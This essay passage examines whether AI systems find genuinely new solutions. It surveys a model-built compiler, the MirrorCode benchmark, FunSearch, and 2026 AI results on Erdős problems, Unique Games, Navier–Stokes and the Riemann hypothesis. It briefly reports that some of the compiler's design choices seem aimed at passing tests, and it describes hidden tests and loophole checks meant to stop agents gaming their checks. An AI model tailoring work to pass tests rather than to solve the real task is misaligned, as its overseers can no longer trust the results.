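In his review, Lattner also argues that language models in general follow the patterns of past work, produce solutions typical of it, and struggle to generalize beyond a measurable goal. The compiler supports the point about generalizing, because several of its design choices seem aimed at passing the tests. It is much weaker evidence that models can't produce less typical solutions, because the instructions called for a conventional compiler, and a human team with the same instructions would very probably have written one too.

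The project does show considerable skill at managing complexity. A compiler has many interdependent parts, and one wrong transformation can silently introduce errors into the programs it produces. Lattner considers it a milestone that an AI system kept such a structure coherent while repairing faults over a long period. Earlier Claude Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Much paid engineering consists of rewriting and migrating existing systems, so this skill can be very valuable even when it produces nothing new.

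### Rebuilding programs in MirrorCode

The MirrorCode benchmark measures a similar skill under stricter conditions. The agent can run the original program on any input and read the documentation, but it can't see the source code. Epoch AI explains that the agent therefore has to devise a structure for the whole program instead of translating it piece by piece. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden so that an agent can't pass by storing the answers to the visible ones.

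According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, one run on a large program lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. The scoring is strict enough that the best versions of the bioinformatics toolkit count as failures, even though they passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests.

Memorization may have helped the agents, since most of the original programs are public. However, they rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorization in Epoch's checks and failed to rebuild others that showed signs of it. Epoch concludes that memorization didn't dominate the results but can't rule out that it contributed.

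Even without any memorization, a perfect MirrorCode score would be little evidence that an agent can find new solutions, because the target is always a program that already exists. An agent might invent a better internal design along the way, but the score would not reflect it. Lattner makes the related, more general point that there is no test suite for an idea that doesn't exist yet.

### Three small results

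Much smaller results can come closer to passing. Demski's 2025 question included a secondhand anecdote about a chemist who couldn't get one step of a synthesis to work. After searching the internet without success, the chemist asked a language model, which explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a change to the setup that worked. The idea seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed it had been published, but further searching turned up nothing.

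If the story is accurate, the suggestion worked and was apparently not on record, though one person's search is limited evidence of that. The third condition is doubtful, because an idea that strikes a chemist as humdrum may be one that an experienced colleague would have suggested. Selection is also a problem, because people retell the suggestions that worked and forget the many that didn't. Demski concluded only that language models had produced more than zero new scientific insights.

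FunSearch's set of 512 points is a firmer case. The grid consists of all lists of eight digits in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2, so it has $3^8 = 6{,}561$ points. Three different points $x$, $y$ and $z$ form a line when

$$x + y + z \equiv 0 \pmod 3$$

in every position, which means that the three digits there are all equal or all different. Any two points determine the third, so a computer can check the whole set by going through its $512 \times 511 / 2 = 130{,}816$ pairs and confirming that the third point is never in the set.

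The largest set known before had 496 points. Multiplying smaller sets together, a routine method, gives only $2 \times 236 = 472$ points, because the best one-dimensional set has two points and the best known seven-dimensional set has 236. The result therefore meets the first three conditions fairly clearly, although the problem is of modest importance. A participant in Demski's discussion added that later attempts with other models had not easily reproduced the 512-point set.

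Credit is less straightforward, because the language model wrote the programs but engineers built the evolutionary search around it and supplied the scoring. Another participant objected that this was hardly a typical case of a language model proving something, and that DeepMind couldn't just keep running the system to get more theorems. That is a fair reason not to credit the language model alone, but the system as a whole found the set, using its own scoring to identify it.

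The fourth condition matters most for a machine that guesses. A program could print random 40-digit numbers, each followed by "is prime". About one in 91 of these statements would be true, and almost all the true ones would be new, because there are around $10^{38}$ primes of that length. But the program wouldn't show which statements are true, so anyone who wanted to know would have to test the numbers. Adding a standard primality test would fix that, but the program would then be a routine method and would fail the third condition.

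Philosophers have discussed a similar contrast between finding and discovering. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, compare the farmers who dug up pieces of China's Terracotta Army in 1974 with Jocelyn Bell Burnell, who detected the first pulsar in 1967. Most people would say only Bell Burnell made a scientific discovery. Duede and Friedman reject the common explanation that discoverers have expert understanding of what they find, because Bell Burnell was a second-year doctoral student who couldn't explain the strange signal. In their view, a discovery either reveals a gap in what people know or bridges one, and an AI system could do either without human-like understanding.

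Their account fits the working test, which doesn't require a system to understand its solution. Bell Burnell noticed that the signal was different, kept collecting data and brought it to a senior colleague, whereas the prime-number program never singles anything out.

### The dispute of 2025

Demski was responding to the researcher Cole Wyeth, who had written that language models had "never done anything important". Wyeth argued that they had proved no theorem anyone cared about and made no new connection in any area of science, although they had apparently memorized more than any human could. Wyeth accepted that models could solve unseen problems by standard methods, but claimed that they couldn't do original research.

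Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) recounts a similar puzzle that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised with a scientist guest. Patel suggested that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorized as much as the models have would notice that two things caused related symptoms and that this pointed to a cure. He asked why the models had found nothing of the kind. The post's author had joked in 2023 that they probably had and that nobody had asked them, but was less sure by 2025.

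Demski doubted Wyeth because predicting text well may require a model of the world, and such a model could contain facts that no single document states. In one experiment Demski cited, researchers further trained a language model only on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it. Each distance places the city somewhere on a circle around a known one, and three circles generally meet at a single point, so the training examples together determined the answer even though none of them contained it.

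As Demski acknowledged, the setup was artificial, and people already knew where Paris was. The experiment shows that a model can put together scattered evidence, but not that models do so for facts nobody knows. Still, it counters the claim that a model can only repeat what its training examples state.

The discussion also covered a mathematics paper in which Ghrist, Gould and Lopez credited language models with an interesting conjecture and a clearer proof of it than their own. They had picked the good proof from many bad ones. The participant who brought up the paper argued that a new insight reached this way would belong to both the people and the model. If everyone credited such work entirely to the humans until a model could do all of it, the participant warned, the model's eventual success would look like a sudden leap. Wyeth replied that the example was unconvincing on its own, because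 the authors had proved the result first and it might not have been new. The warning is still a sensible reason to record who did what, as the fourth condition requires, even when people and a model both contributed.

### Is everything recombination?

Sceptics often say that language models only rearrange what people have already thought, and the usual reply is that people do the same. Jon Udell, quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog (2024), considered most creative acts to be new combinations of known ideas and methods. He thought truly new ideas were very rare and expected none from language models. If he is right, a result can be a recombination and still be creative.

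The reply is right that recombination doesn't disqualify a solution from being new, but this proves less than it seems to. Every novel rearranges the same alphabet and every proof rearranges the same few rules of logic, so at that level everything is recombination. Calling something a recombination is informative only if we also specify the parts and how hard it was to find the right way to join them.

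Finding a good combination of known ideas can be very hard, and doing so is an achievement in itself. A million ideas form about 500 billion pairs, which would take a person around 16,000 years to consider at one per second, and about $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ groups of three. Nearly all of these combinations are worthless. Connecting a standard login page to a standard database is routine, but joining two distant branches of mathematics to settle an old conjecture is not, even if every lemma was already in print. The known methods in the third condition therefore include only the routine ways of combining ideas.

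Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorted most AI results in mathematics up to August 2026 into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. Many of these could be new solutions under the test, since the missing idea may be to apply a known technique where no expert had thought to use it. Most human mathematics would probably fall in or near the same two groups.

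### Learning from examples alone

A more technical argument for scepticism is that the first stage of training doesn't reward a model for doing better than its human examples. In this stage, the model learns to predict human text, and its error is lowest when the probability it gives each continuation matches how often people would write it. An ideal predictor would therefore write what people would have written, so if people solve a certain problem one time in a thousand, it would solve it equally rarely.

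*Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (Cunningham, 2026) builds on this idea. It calls models that learn from human judgement "knowledge-sharing", because they can bring expert knowledge to people who lack it but rarely exceed human expertise. "Knowledge-creating" models also train against the real world, for example by running a program and measuring its speed, so human judgement no longer limits them. Cunningham regards the distinction as a continuum, and wrote in February 2026 that developers were clearly starting to move towards the knowledge-creating end.

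The argument about imitation supports "rarely" better than "never". One exception is the combining of evidence, as in the Paris experiment. Another is that errors can cancel out. If three experts are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right with probability

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784.$$

A model that learned from all three and gave the most common answer would beat each of them. A third exception is repeated sampling with a reliable checker, which let FunSearch succeed even though each attempt was very unlikely to work.

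Franceschelli and Musolesi argue for a narrower limit. They accept that agents can combine and explore ideas, but argue that they can't yet transform a field, because each action, including inventing new tools, still comes from a probabilistic model of human language. As an example of work that falls short of transformation, they cite a physics result from early 2026 about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together.

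Anthropic (2026) describes a case in which physicists had calculated by hand, for small numbers of gluons, a quantity used to predict gluon collisions. Physicists had long assumed that this quantity was zero in cases like these. The expressions for it became unmanageable as the number of gluons grew, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, found a pattern and proposed one formula for any number of gluons. A version of the model with additional software independently derived the same formula and proved it in about 12 hours. People chose the problem, but the model produced the general formula and the proof. There is therefore a much stronger case for calling this single formula a new solution than for the 100,000-line compiler from about the same time.

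Franceschelli and Musolesi classify this as extending a pattern, which seems right. It is less convincing as evidence of a limit in principle. A language model can assign some probability to a sentence nobody has written, including one that proposes a new geometry, so an idea from such a model isn't necessarily confined to the existing rules. They also accept that further training could push a model away from human patterns, as reinforcement learning can. There is also no accepted test for transformation, a problem they call possibly unsolvable. Their suggestions for convincing evidence include a new programming paradigm and an unprecedented artistic style, but people usually recognize these only after others have adopted them.

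Cunningham offers one practical sign that a model is creating knowledge, which is that using billions of tokens on a single open problem may be worthwhile. When a model draws on existing knowledge, asking once gets most of the value and asking again adds little. But heavy token use doesn't show that the result is new, since Carlini's agents read two billion tokens while building a textbook compiler.

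He also points out that a reasonably capable model can often translate an odd-looking problem into a standard one and apply the textbook method. Such a problem seems to require originality but is routine for anyone who sees the translation. To avoid this, evaluators can make problems so strange that they are hard to translate, or ask for progress on the standard problems themselves.

### Claims that events have overtaken

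In the discussion with Demski, Wyeth gave a usable standard, which was that proving any open mathematical conjecture would count as long as nobody had constructed it for that purpose. AI systems have now met this standard many times, with the proofs of 2026. Wyeth's claim that language models had produced no new insight was arguable in early 2025, when the main counterexamples were a rumour and FunSearch. That claim and the prediction that language models could not do original research are both false today.

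Patel's remark has fared the same way. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes a version from April 2025, in which Patel said that, as far as he knew, the models hadn't made a single new discovery. By August 2026, METR could list three AI-assisted solutions to problems from well-known lists that mathematicians had drawn up years earlier. Slashdot reported in 2025 that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, had made a similar claim. He held that AI wasn't creating new knowledge and only filled in the blanks between known facts. The first part of his claim is now wrong. The second is harder to judge, because those blanks can include open problems that experts have failed to solve for decades.

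According to METR's figures, developers of the data-transfer tool cURL disclosed 9 security flaws in 2025 and 36 in the first half of 2026, and 15 of the 36 had some sign of AI involvement. Each flaw was new to the public record, but 12 of those 15 were of low severity. Finding another mistake of a familiar type adds a new fact but no new method, so the number of discoveries can rise steeply while new solutions remain rare.

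Cunningham's distinction has held up well, but it doesn't explain everything. Training against measurable results should help most where a single number measures progress. METR looked at seven such measures, including the speed of training a small language model and the strength of a chess program, and found no clear acceleration up to August. One possible explanation is that AI companies keep their best improvements to themselves. METR also suggests that people may have spent far more on finding security flaws than on these problems, or that some kinds of problem are harder for language models.

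The rest of Patel's puzzle is about efficiency. A person who had read all of medicine might casually notice a promising connection, while many of the AI discoveries have taken effort from people who chose the problem, trained the model or arranged for the result to be checked. METR warns that even a generic prompt can hide the human expertise involved. When a system answers a short prompt correctly, that shows what it can do once someone has given it a suitable problem, but not whether it would have noticed the problem on its own.

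## AI solutions to open problems in mathematics and computer science

Open problems that specialists have worked on for decades are about as far from routine programming as checkable tasks get. In May 2026 an AI system solved a prominent one on its own, and over the next six months AI systems solved several of the most famous ones in mathematics. The results differ in where the decisive idea came from, and in some cases nobody knows yet.

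### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A row of points spaced 1 apart gives $n-1$ pairs. A square grid gives about $2n$, because most points have four neighbours and counting neighbours counts each pair twice.

A grid gives more pairs at distance 1 if you pick a longer distance and then shrink the grid until that distance becomes 1. Since $65 = 1^2 + 8^2 = 4^2 + 7^2$, most points in a large grid have 16 neighbours at distance $\sqrt{65}$, such as the point one step across and eight up, or the point seven left and four down. That makes about $8n$ pairs, which are all at distance 1 after the grid is shrunk by a factor of $\sqrt{65}$. The number 65 is $5 \times 13$. Multiplying it by another suitable prime, 17, gives 1,105, which is a sum of two squares in four ways, so the number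 of neighbours doubles to 32. Multiplying by the next suitable prime, 29, doubles it again to 64. But the distance is then about 179 steps, and the grid must be much wider than that before most points have all 64 neighbours.

Erdős showed that this method yields about

$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

pairs for a constant $C$. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does fundamentally better, meaning that no fixed extra amount in the exponent is possible for large $n$. Most experts believed him.

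The conjecture is false. OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for infinitely many values of $n$ and a fixed $\delta > 0$. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. This is a tiny gain, since $n^{0.014}$ doubles only when $n$ grows by a factor of about $3 \times 10^{21}$. But $\delta$ doesn't shrink as $n$ grows, unlike the extra term in Erdős's exponent.

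### From the square grid to larger number systems

You can treat the points of a square grid as the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a + bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of $-1$. Some ordinary primes split into two factors in this system. For example, $5 = (2+i)(2-i)$. Dividing one factor by the other gives $(3+4i)/5$, which has absolute value 1 because $3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$, so adding this number to any point moves it a distance of exactly 1. Each further prime that splits gives another choice of factor and so more moves of length 1, which is why 13 and 17 each doubled the number of neighbours.

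Erdős added primes within a single number system. OpenAI's model instead used a fixed set of primes in larger and larger number systems, called number fields, where the same prime splits into more and more factors.

A simplified version of the argument appears in a companion paper by nine mathematicians, Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. It needs only one prime, which splits into $f$ pairs of factors in a suitable number field $K$. Each pair offers $k+1$ choices, so there are $(k+1)^f$ combinations. Not all of them correspond to different numbers in $K$, but the loss is at most a factor $h(K)$, known as the class number. If $U$ is the set of resulting numbers with absolute value 1, then

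$$|U| \ge \frac{(k+1)^f}{h(K)}.$$

In most sequences of increasingly large fields, $h(K)$ could grow fast enough to cancel the gain. The model used a sequence called an infinite class field tower, in which $h(K)$ is at most $r^{2f}$ for a fixed number $r$. If $k$ is large enough, the number of unit moves then grows exponentially with $f$.

The last step turns this into points in the plane. Each number in $K$ has $f$ coordinates, and each coordinate is itself a point in the plane. The construction collects all suitable numbers whose coordinates stay within a fixed bound and keeps just one coordinate of each. For fixed $A$ and $B$, this produces

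$$n \le A^f \text{ points} \quad\text{and at least}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}B^f \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,n^{\log B/\log A} \text{ unit distances}.$$

When $k$ is large enough, $B$ is larger than $A$, so the exponent stays above 1 however large $f$ becomes. In this simplified version, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about $6 \times 10^{-38}$, but that is enough to refute the conjecture.

### Where the ideas came from

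The model was a general-purpose one that OpenAI had been testing on a collection of Erdős's problems. It produced the argument in one go, and people later used another AI tool to improve the write-up. So people supplied the problem but no mathematical help.

Most of the techniques were already known. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to obtain infinite class field towers in 1964. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh counted combinations in the same way for another purpose in 2007, and Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna showed in 2021 how to build towers in which infinitely many primes split completely. Researchers had also used such towers to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in many dimensions, where a high-dimensional system is a natural choice. The new step was to let the size of the field grow without limit in order to place points in a flat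 plane.

Alon and colleagues each added a personal reflection, and they disagreed about how original the construction was. Arul Shankar rated its originality highest. He wrote that fixing the primes and varying the field is familiar in parts of number theory, but that using a tower of growing fields is much less so. He concluded that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Noga Alon, who thought it fair to say that everyone in the field had tried the problem, called the construction elegant and clever.

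Timothy Gowers at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He believed a proof would have taken a major new idea, and he spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians were finished. He was relieved to learn that the model had instead found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer doing that by trying many things and getting lucky, though he didn't claim that this had happened. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, was also less surprised once he learned that the construction was a natural, if highly non-trivial, extension of the original grid.

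Gowers tried to make the disagreement measurable. His group at Cambridge has discussed defining a proof's difficulty as roughly

$$2^k + t,$$

where $k$ is the length in bits of the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof, and $t$ is the time the expert would then need. The term $2^k$ is there because an expert without the hints could try every possible set of that length. Ten bits of hints would take about a thousand tries, and forty bits about a trillion. For the unit distance problem, Gowers suggested three hints:

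1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Take the best known construction and generalise it.
3. Try number fields of increasing degree, but keep the primes small.

He guessed that these, perhaps with a few more, would take an expert most of the way to a proof, and that proving a related conjecture by Larry Guth and Nets Katz would need many more. Like the one-sentence hint that solved the chessboard puzzle, this suggests that what was missing was an idea rather than long work. It also suggests that a system that makes many attempts could have found the idea, since $k$ bits of hints correspond to a chance of about one in $2^k$ per attempt.

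Melanie Matchett Wood believed that the experts behind the companion paper would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier to look for one. If so, solving the problem took less of an idea than its age suggests. But telling the group to look for a counterexample would already have given it Gowers's first hint, and Wood added that nobody had a particular reason to form such a group. Gowers had thought a little about the problem but had never considered trying to disprove it.

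### Patience and breadth

Jacob Tsimerman tried to disprove the conjecture and failed. He had thought of using fields of increasing size, but found the approach frightening because it takes a lot of time and often doesn't work. Sawin explains why the attempt would have looked hopeless. The most natural generalisation replaces the Gaussian integers with one larger field and then takes more and more points, but the main term is the same as in Erdős's bound for every choice of field. Someone who tried a few fields would see no improvement and no reason to expect one from a sequence of increasingly large fields.

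The model's written reasoning shows that it spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample and went quickly through ideas from many areas. According to Shankar, once it reached the crucial idea, it worked methodically towards the proof. In Tsimerman's view, AI systems have an advantage because they can keep going for longer than mathematicians, and in more treacherous territory, without getting overwhelmed.

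Bloom thought that patience mattered only together with wide knowledge. To find the construction, a person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, doubt Erdős, believe that number fields could help, and know class field theory well enough to recognise that existing results were sufficient. Few people met all four conditions. Daniel Litt concluded that specialisation may have caused mathematicians to miss some good results. Victor Wang pointed out that sequences of growing fields had already been decisive elsewhere, and asked whether the people who built those sequences had expected an AI company to use them for headline results.

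Tsimerman also warned against calling a finished proof obvious. His own failure supports this warning, because he came close to the right idea before anyone knew it would work.

The counterexample is a new solution by the working test from the previous section. The nine mathematicians confirmed the argument, traced its parts through the literature, and found no earlier version. Many capable people had failed to solve the problem, and the model supplied the new part of the argument. Others soon built on it, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Bloom and three colleagues used related techniques to disprove a version of another well-known Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of sets of numbers.

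### Working through lists of problems

A single success doesn't show how often such attempts fail. Litt noted that the best autonomous results in mathematics have come from running AI on whole lists of open problems and solving some of them. In May 2026, according to Quanta Magazine, a Google DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or about 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. These problems vary widely in difficulty, and some were open only because few people had looked at them. In January, a DeepMind-led team had gone through 700 problems, solving four and finding forgotten solutions to nine others.

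Two hobbyists in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, got notable results with publicly available models. They found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they presented problems as easier than they were. A failed attempt may therefore be due more to the prompt than to the limits of the model's ability.

Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* describes one of Price's successes. The mathematician Terence Tao said that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves. The model instead used a formula that was well known in related areas but that nobody had thought to apply to this kind of question. This resembles the solution to the unit distance problem, which also applied known mathematics in a new way. The model's proof was badly written, and an expert had to work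 out what it meant.

### The Jacobian conjecture

The next famous result was also a counterexample. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which are rules that move every point of a space using only addition and multiplication. An example in two dimensions is

$$F(x, y) = (x + y^2,\; y).$$

The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. For $F$ it is 1 everywhere. Another polynomial map undoes $F$ by taking $(u, v)$ back to $(u - v^2, v)$. The conjecture was that every polynomial map whose determinant is a nonzero constant can be undone by another polynomial map.

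On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced that it is false. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge used Claude Fable 5, which worked on the problem during the football World Cup final. According to the article, another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had suggested the problem. Several mathematicians independently verified the result, which applies in three or more dimensions and leaves the two-dimensional case open.

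A counterexample to this conjecture is far easier to check than to find. Checking it involves calculating a determinant and showing that the map sends two different points to the same place, so it can't be undone. This suits a system that can make many attempts, because almost every wrong candidate fails a mechanical test. Experts can also be certain of the answer without learning much about how the model found it. Decades of failed human attempts suggest that routine methods weren't enough, but experts can't tell from the counterexample alone whether the model had a new idea about such maps or a better way of searching through them.

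### Unique games

The Unique Games Conjecture was a central open question about which problems computers can solve efficiently. In a unique game, you give each variable one of $k$ labels. Each rule links two variables, and for any label on one, exactly one label on the other satisfies the rule. If some labelling satisfies every rule, you can find it easily by trying each label for one variable and following the rules from there to the other variables.

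In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that this becomes infeasible as soon as a small share of the rules has to fail. More precisely, he conjectured that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a number of labels $k$ for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games where some labelling satisfies at least a share $1 - \varepsilon$ of the rules from games where no labelling satisfies more than a share $\varepsilon$. (A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would also solve every problem whose answers are easy to check.) If he is right, no efficient algorithm can do better than the standard approximate methods for many practical problems.

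OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture on October 6, 2026, together with hundreds of other results. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for many years, at first found the text close to unreadable because it cited earlier work without explaining why it was relevant, according to *The Mathocalypse* by her husband, Scott Aaronson (2026). But she also said that the proof contains a completely new construction. This goes well beyond what most experts said about the unit distance result, and Moshkovitz knows what the field had already tried. Her judgement is still an early one, because Aaronson wrote that hardly anyone had yet understood any of the released proofs. The paper did come with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

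Human mathematicians were also getting close. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three researchers rushed out a milestone result when they heard rumours of the AI proof. According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), they were Dor Minzer of MIT, who had spent seven years on related questions, and two doctoral students. They posted 95 pages within three days, with a note that the mathematics was complete but the writing wasn't. They had proved the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture, a related but weaker statement, using a new kind of error-correcting code.

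The best human team also needed a new construction and reached a weaker result, so a competent person probably could not have settled the full conjecture by routine methods. However, Huxiu reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the released papers a day later because of sign errors and corrected fourteen others. Therefore, expert opinion on results from the same batch that have no Lean version deserves more caution.

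### Navier–Stokes and the credit dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u \cdot \nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu \Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla \cdot u = 0.$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity, $p$ its pressure, $\nu$ its viscosity and $f$ an outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, is to determine whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. As Quanta Magazine explains, mathematicians have sometimes used awkward forces to make fluids behave strangely, but any force in the prize problem has to be smooth.

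In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had found a proof in 88 hours that a smooth force can cause blowup. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, points out that much human research came before the agents' work, and asks what counts as an AI discovery. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* traces the general approach to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

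Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been using the same approach with Alpöge. According to Willison's summary of Buckmaster's account, the two had worked on the problem for almost a year, with extensive help from Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools, and had a breakthrough on August 15. They then heard that OpenAI had learned of a major result at Anthropic, and found out that an OpenAI team was working on a related problem in a similar way. Buckmaster believes OpenAI took up the approach because of his and Alpöge's unpublished work. He says that hardly anyone else was pursuing it and that a model given only the problem wouldn't arrive at it in a few days. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that what Buckmaster typed into its coding tool could not have influenced its model.

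In Gowers's terms, the dispute is about whether people gave the agents a short hint to look for blowup with a smooth force, using the methods of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Such a hint could save an enormous amount of searching. If the agents received it, the 88-hour run is evidence that AI can carry out a very hard plan, but weaker evidence that AI can find one. If they chose the route from the published literature, the run is also evidence that AI can recognise a promising approach. The remaining work was not routine in either case, since specialists who knew the route had not finished it by the start of the year.

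On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, also with a great deal of AI help, in which the fluid blows up without any outside force.

### Three attempts at the Riemann hypothesis

The same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859 as a statement about where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero. It amounts to a claim about how regularly the prime numbers occur. If $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$, and $\mathrm{Li}(x)$ is a standard estimate of it, the hypothesis is equivalent to

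$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{Li}(x)| \le C\sqrt{x}\,\log x$$

for some constant $C$ and all $x \ge 2$. The estimate is then never off by much more than the square root of $x$.

AI systems worked on the Riemann hypothesis three times within a few months. In August, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it and left the mathematical decisions to the model. Claude failed to solve the problem, but Anthropic says it raised the share of the zeta function's zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%, drawing on decades of human research. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reports that about 650 of the model's ideas failed. The number theorist James Maynard saw no way to get from this advance to a proof of the hypothesis, and the magazine judged that the problem was no closer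 to a solution than before.

In October, OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that allows larger errors in the estimate by replacing $\sqrt{x}$ with $x^\theta$ for some fixed $\theta$ below 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that most of the important consequences of the full hypothesis follow from this version. Number theorists have worked through the proof, which makes it one of the better understood results of the autumn. It introduces no new concepts, although they had long expected that a proof would have to. Alexander Dunn, whose own techniques the model used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

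The full proof followed in November. Alpöge directed the work, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that, unlike other recent AI results, it seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model. Alpöge wrote that Claude had far outpaced him near the end. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in that language. Within a day, independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that they also made sure the code states the hypothesis correctly and doesn't exploit a loophole in the software.

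What is new in the proof is still unknown. Alpöge published only a brief outline, and one expert told Quanta Magazine that it "reads like it was written by an insane person". Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a written version runs to 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge suspects most of it is unnecessary.

In March, Tao had said that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they are fairly sure a proof requires a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. This suggests that the 17 million lines contain a major idea, though experts had expected the same of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis and were wrong. The proof might instead consist mostly of known techniques, carried much further than any group of people could have managed. If so, the problem that looked hardest in mathematics would have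 been partly a matter of labor, and the AI's advantage would have been scale. The solution would still be new, because no competent person could have reached it by known methods with a feasible amount of work.

A second proof may help to settle this. Williams reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 900-page draft without AI, which mathematicians are still checking. If it is correct, they can check whether both proofs depend on the same central idea.

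### The pace of discovery

Famous results get disproportionate attention, so in August 2026 METR looked for a change in the overall rate of discovery. Its clearest finding was about software security flaws. Disclosed flaws in the encryption library OpenSSL rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026, and METR confirmed that AI found 18 of them. Disclosed flaws in the Firefox browser and Microsoft's products also rose sharply, but only a small share showed any sign of AI involvement. The number of flaws that attackers used grew much more slowly, which suggests that many of the additional flaws were minor.

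METR found a likely but modest acceleration in mathematics. Researchers posted 743 combinatorics papers in July 2026, up from 377 in January, but paper counts are a poor guide to the number of discoveries. Ben Green's list of 100 open problems in combinatorics, number theory and related fields is more informative. Mathematicians solved just under two of the problems a year from 2019 to 2025, and by August 2026 another three had been solved at least in part, two of them with AI.

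Optimisation showed no such change. The chess program Stockfish kept improving at about 50 rating points a year, with almost no credited help from language models. The best bound on the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices hadn't changed since 2024. One AI system cut the record time for training a small image classifier by about 23%, but that wasn't unusually large by historical standards.

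Later events have made several of the mathematical entries in METR's survey out of date, along with its cautious description of mathematics. Its findings on optimisation have had no comparable correction. METR counted no AI solutions among the problems David Hilbert set in 1900 and one among Stephen Smale's problems of 1998, and listed six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems as open. The Riemann hypothesis is on all three lists, and the Navier–Stokes problem is on the last two. METR called the Hilbert and Millennium lists too sparse to show a trend, and that objection still applies, because two or three solutions can't establish a rate.

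Besides the reasons METR suggests, the gap between the two fields may exist partly because chess programs and matrix multiplication have fewer overlooked connections left to find, since specialists have spent years competing to improve a single number in each.

### Solving problems and understanding them

On September 11, 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They wrote that solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Mathematicians valued the great open problems largely because people expected to learn so much on the way to a solution, so a solution that a machine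 produces without that learning loses much of its value.

The Riemann proof illustrates the worry. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." De Toffoli and Duede go further than the medallists in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that the AI results don't qualify. By that definition, Alpöge's code establishes that the hypothesis is true but isn't a proof of it.

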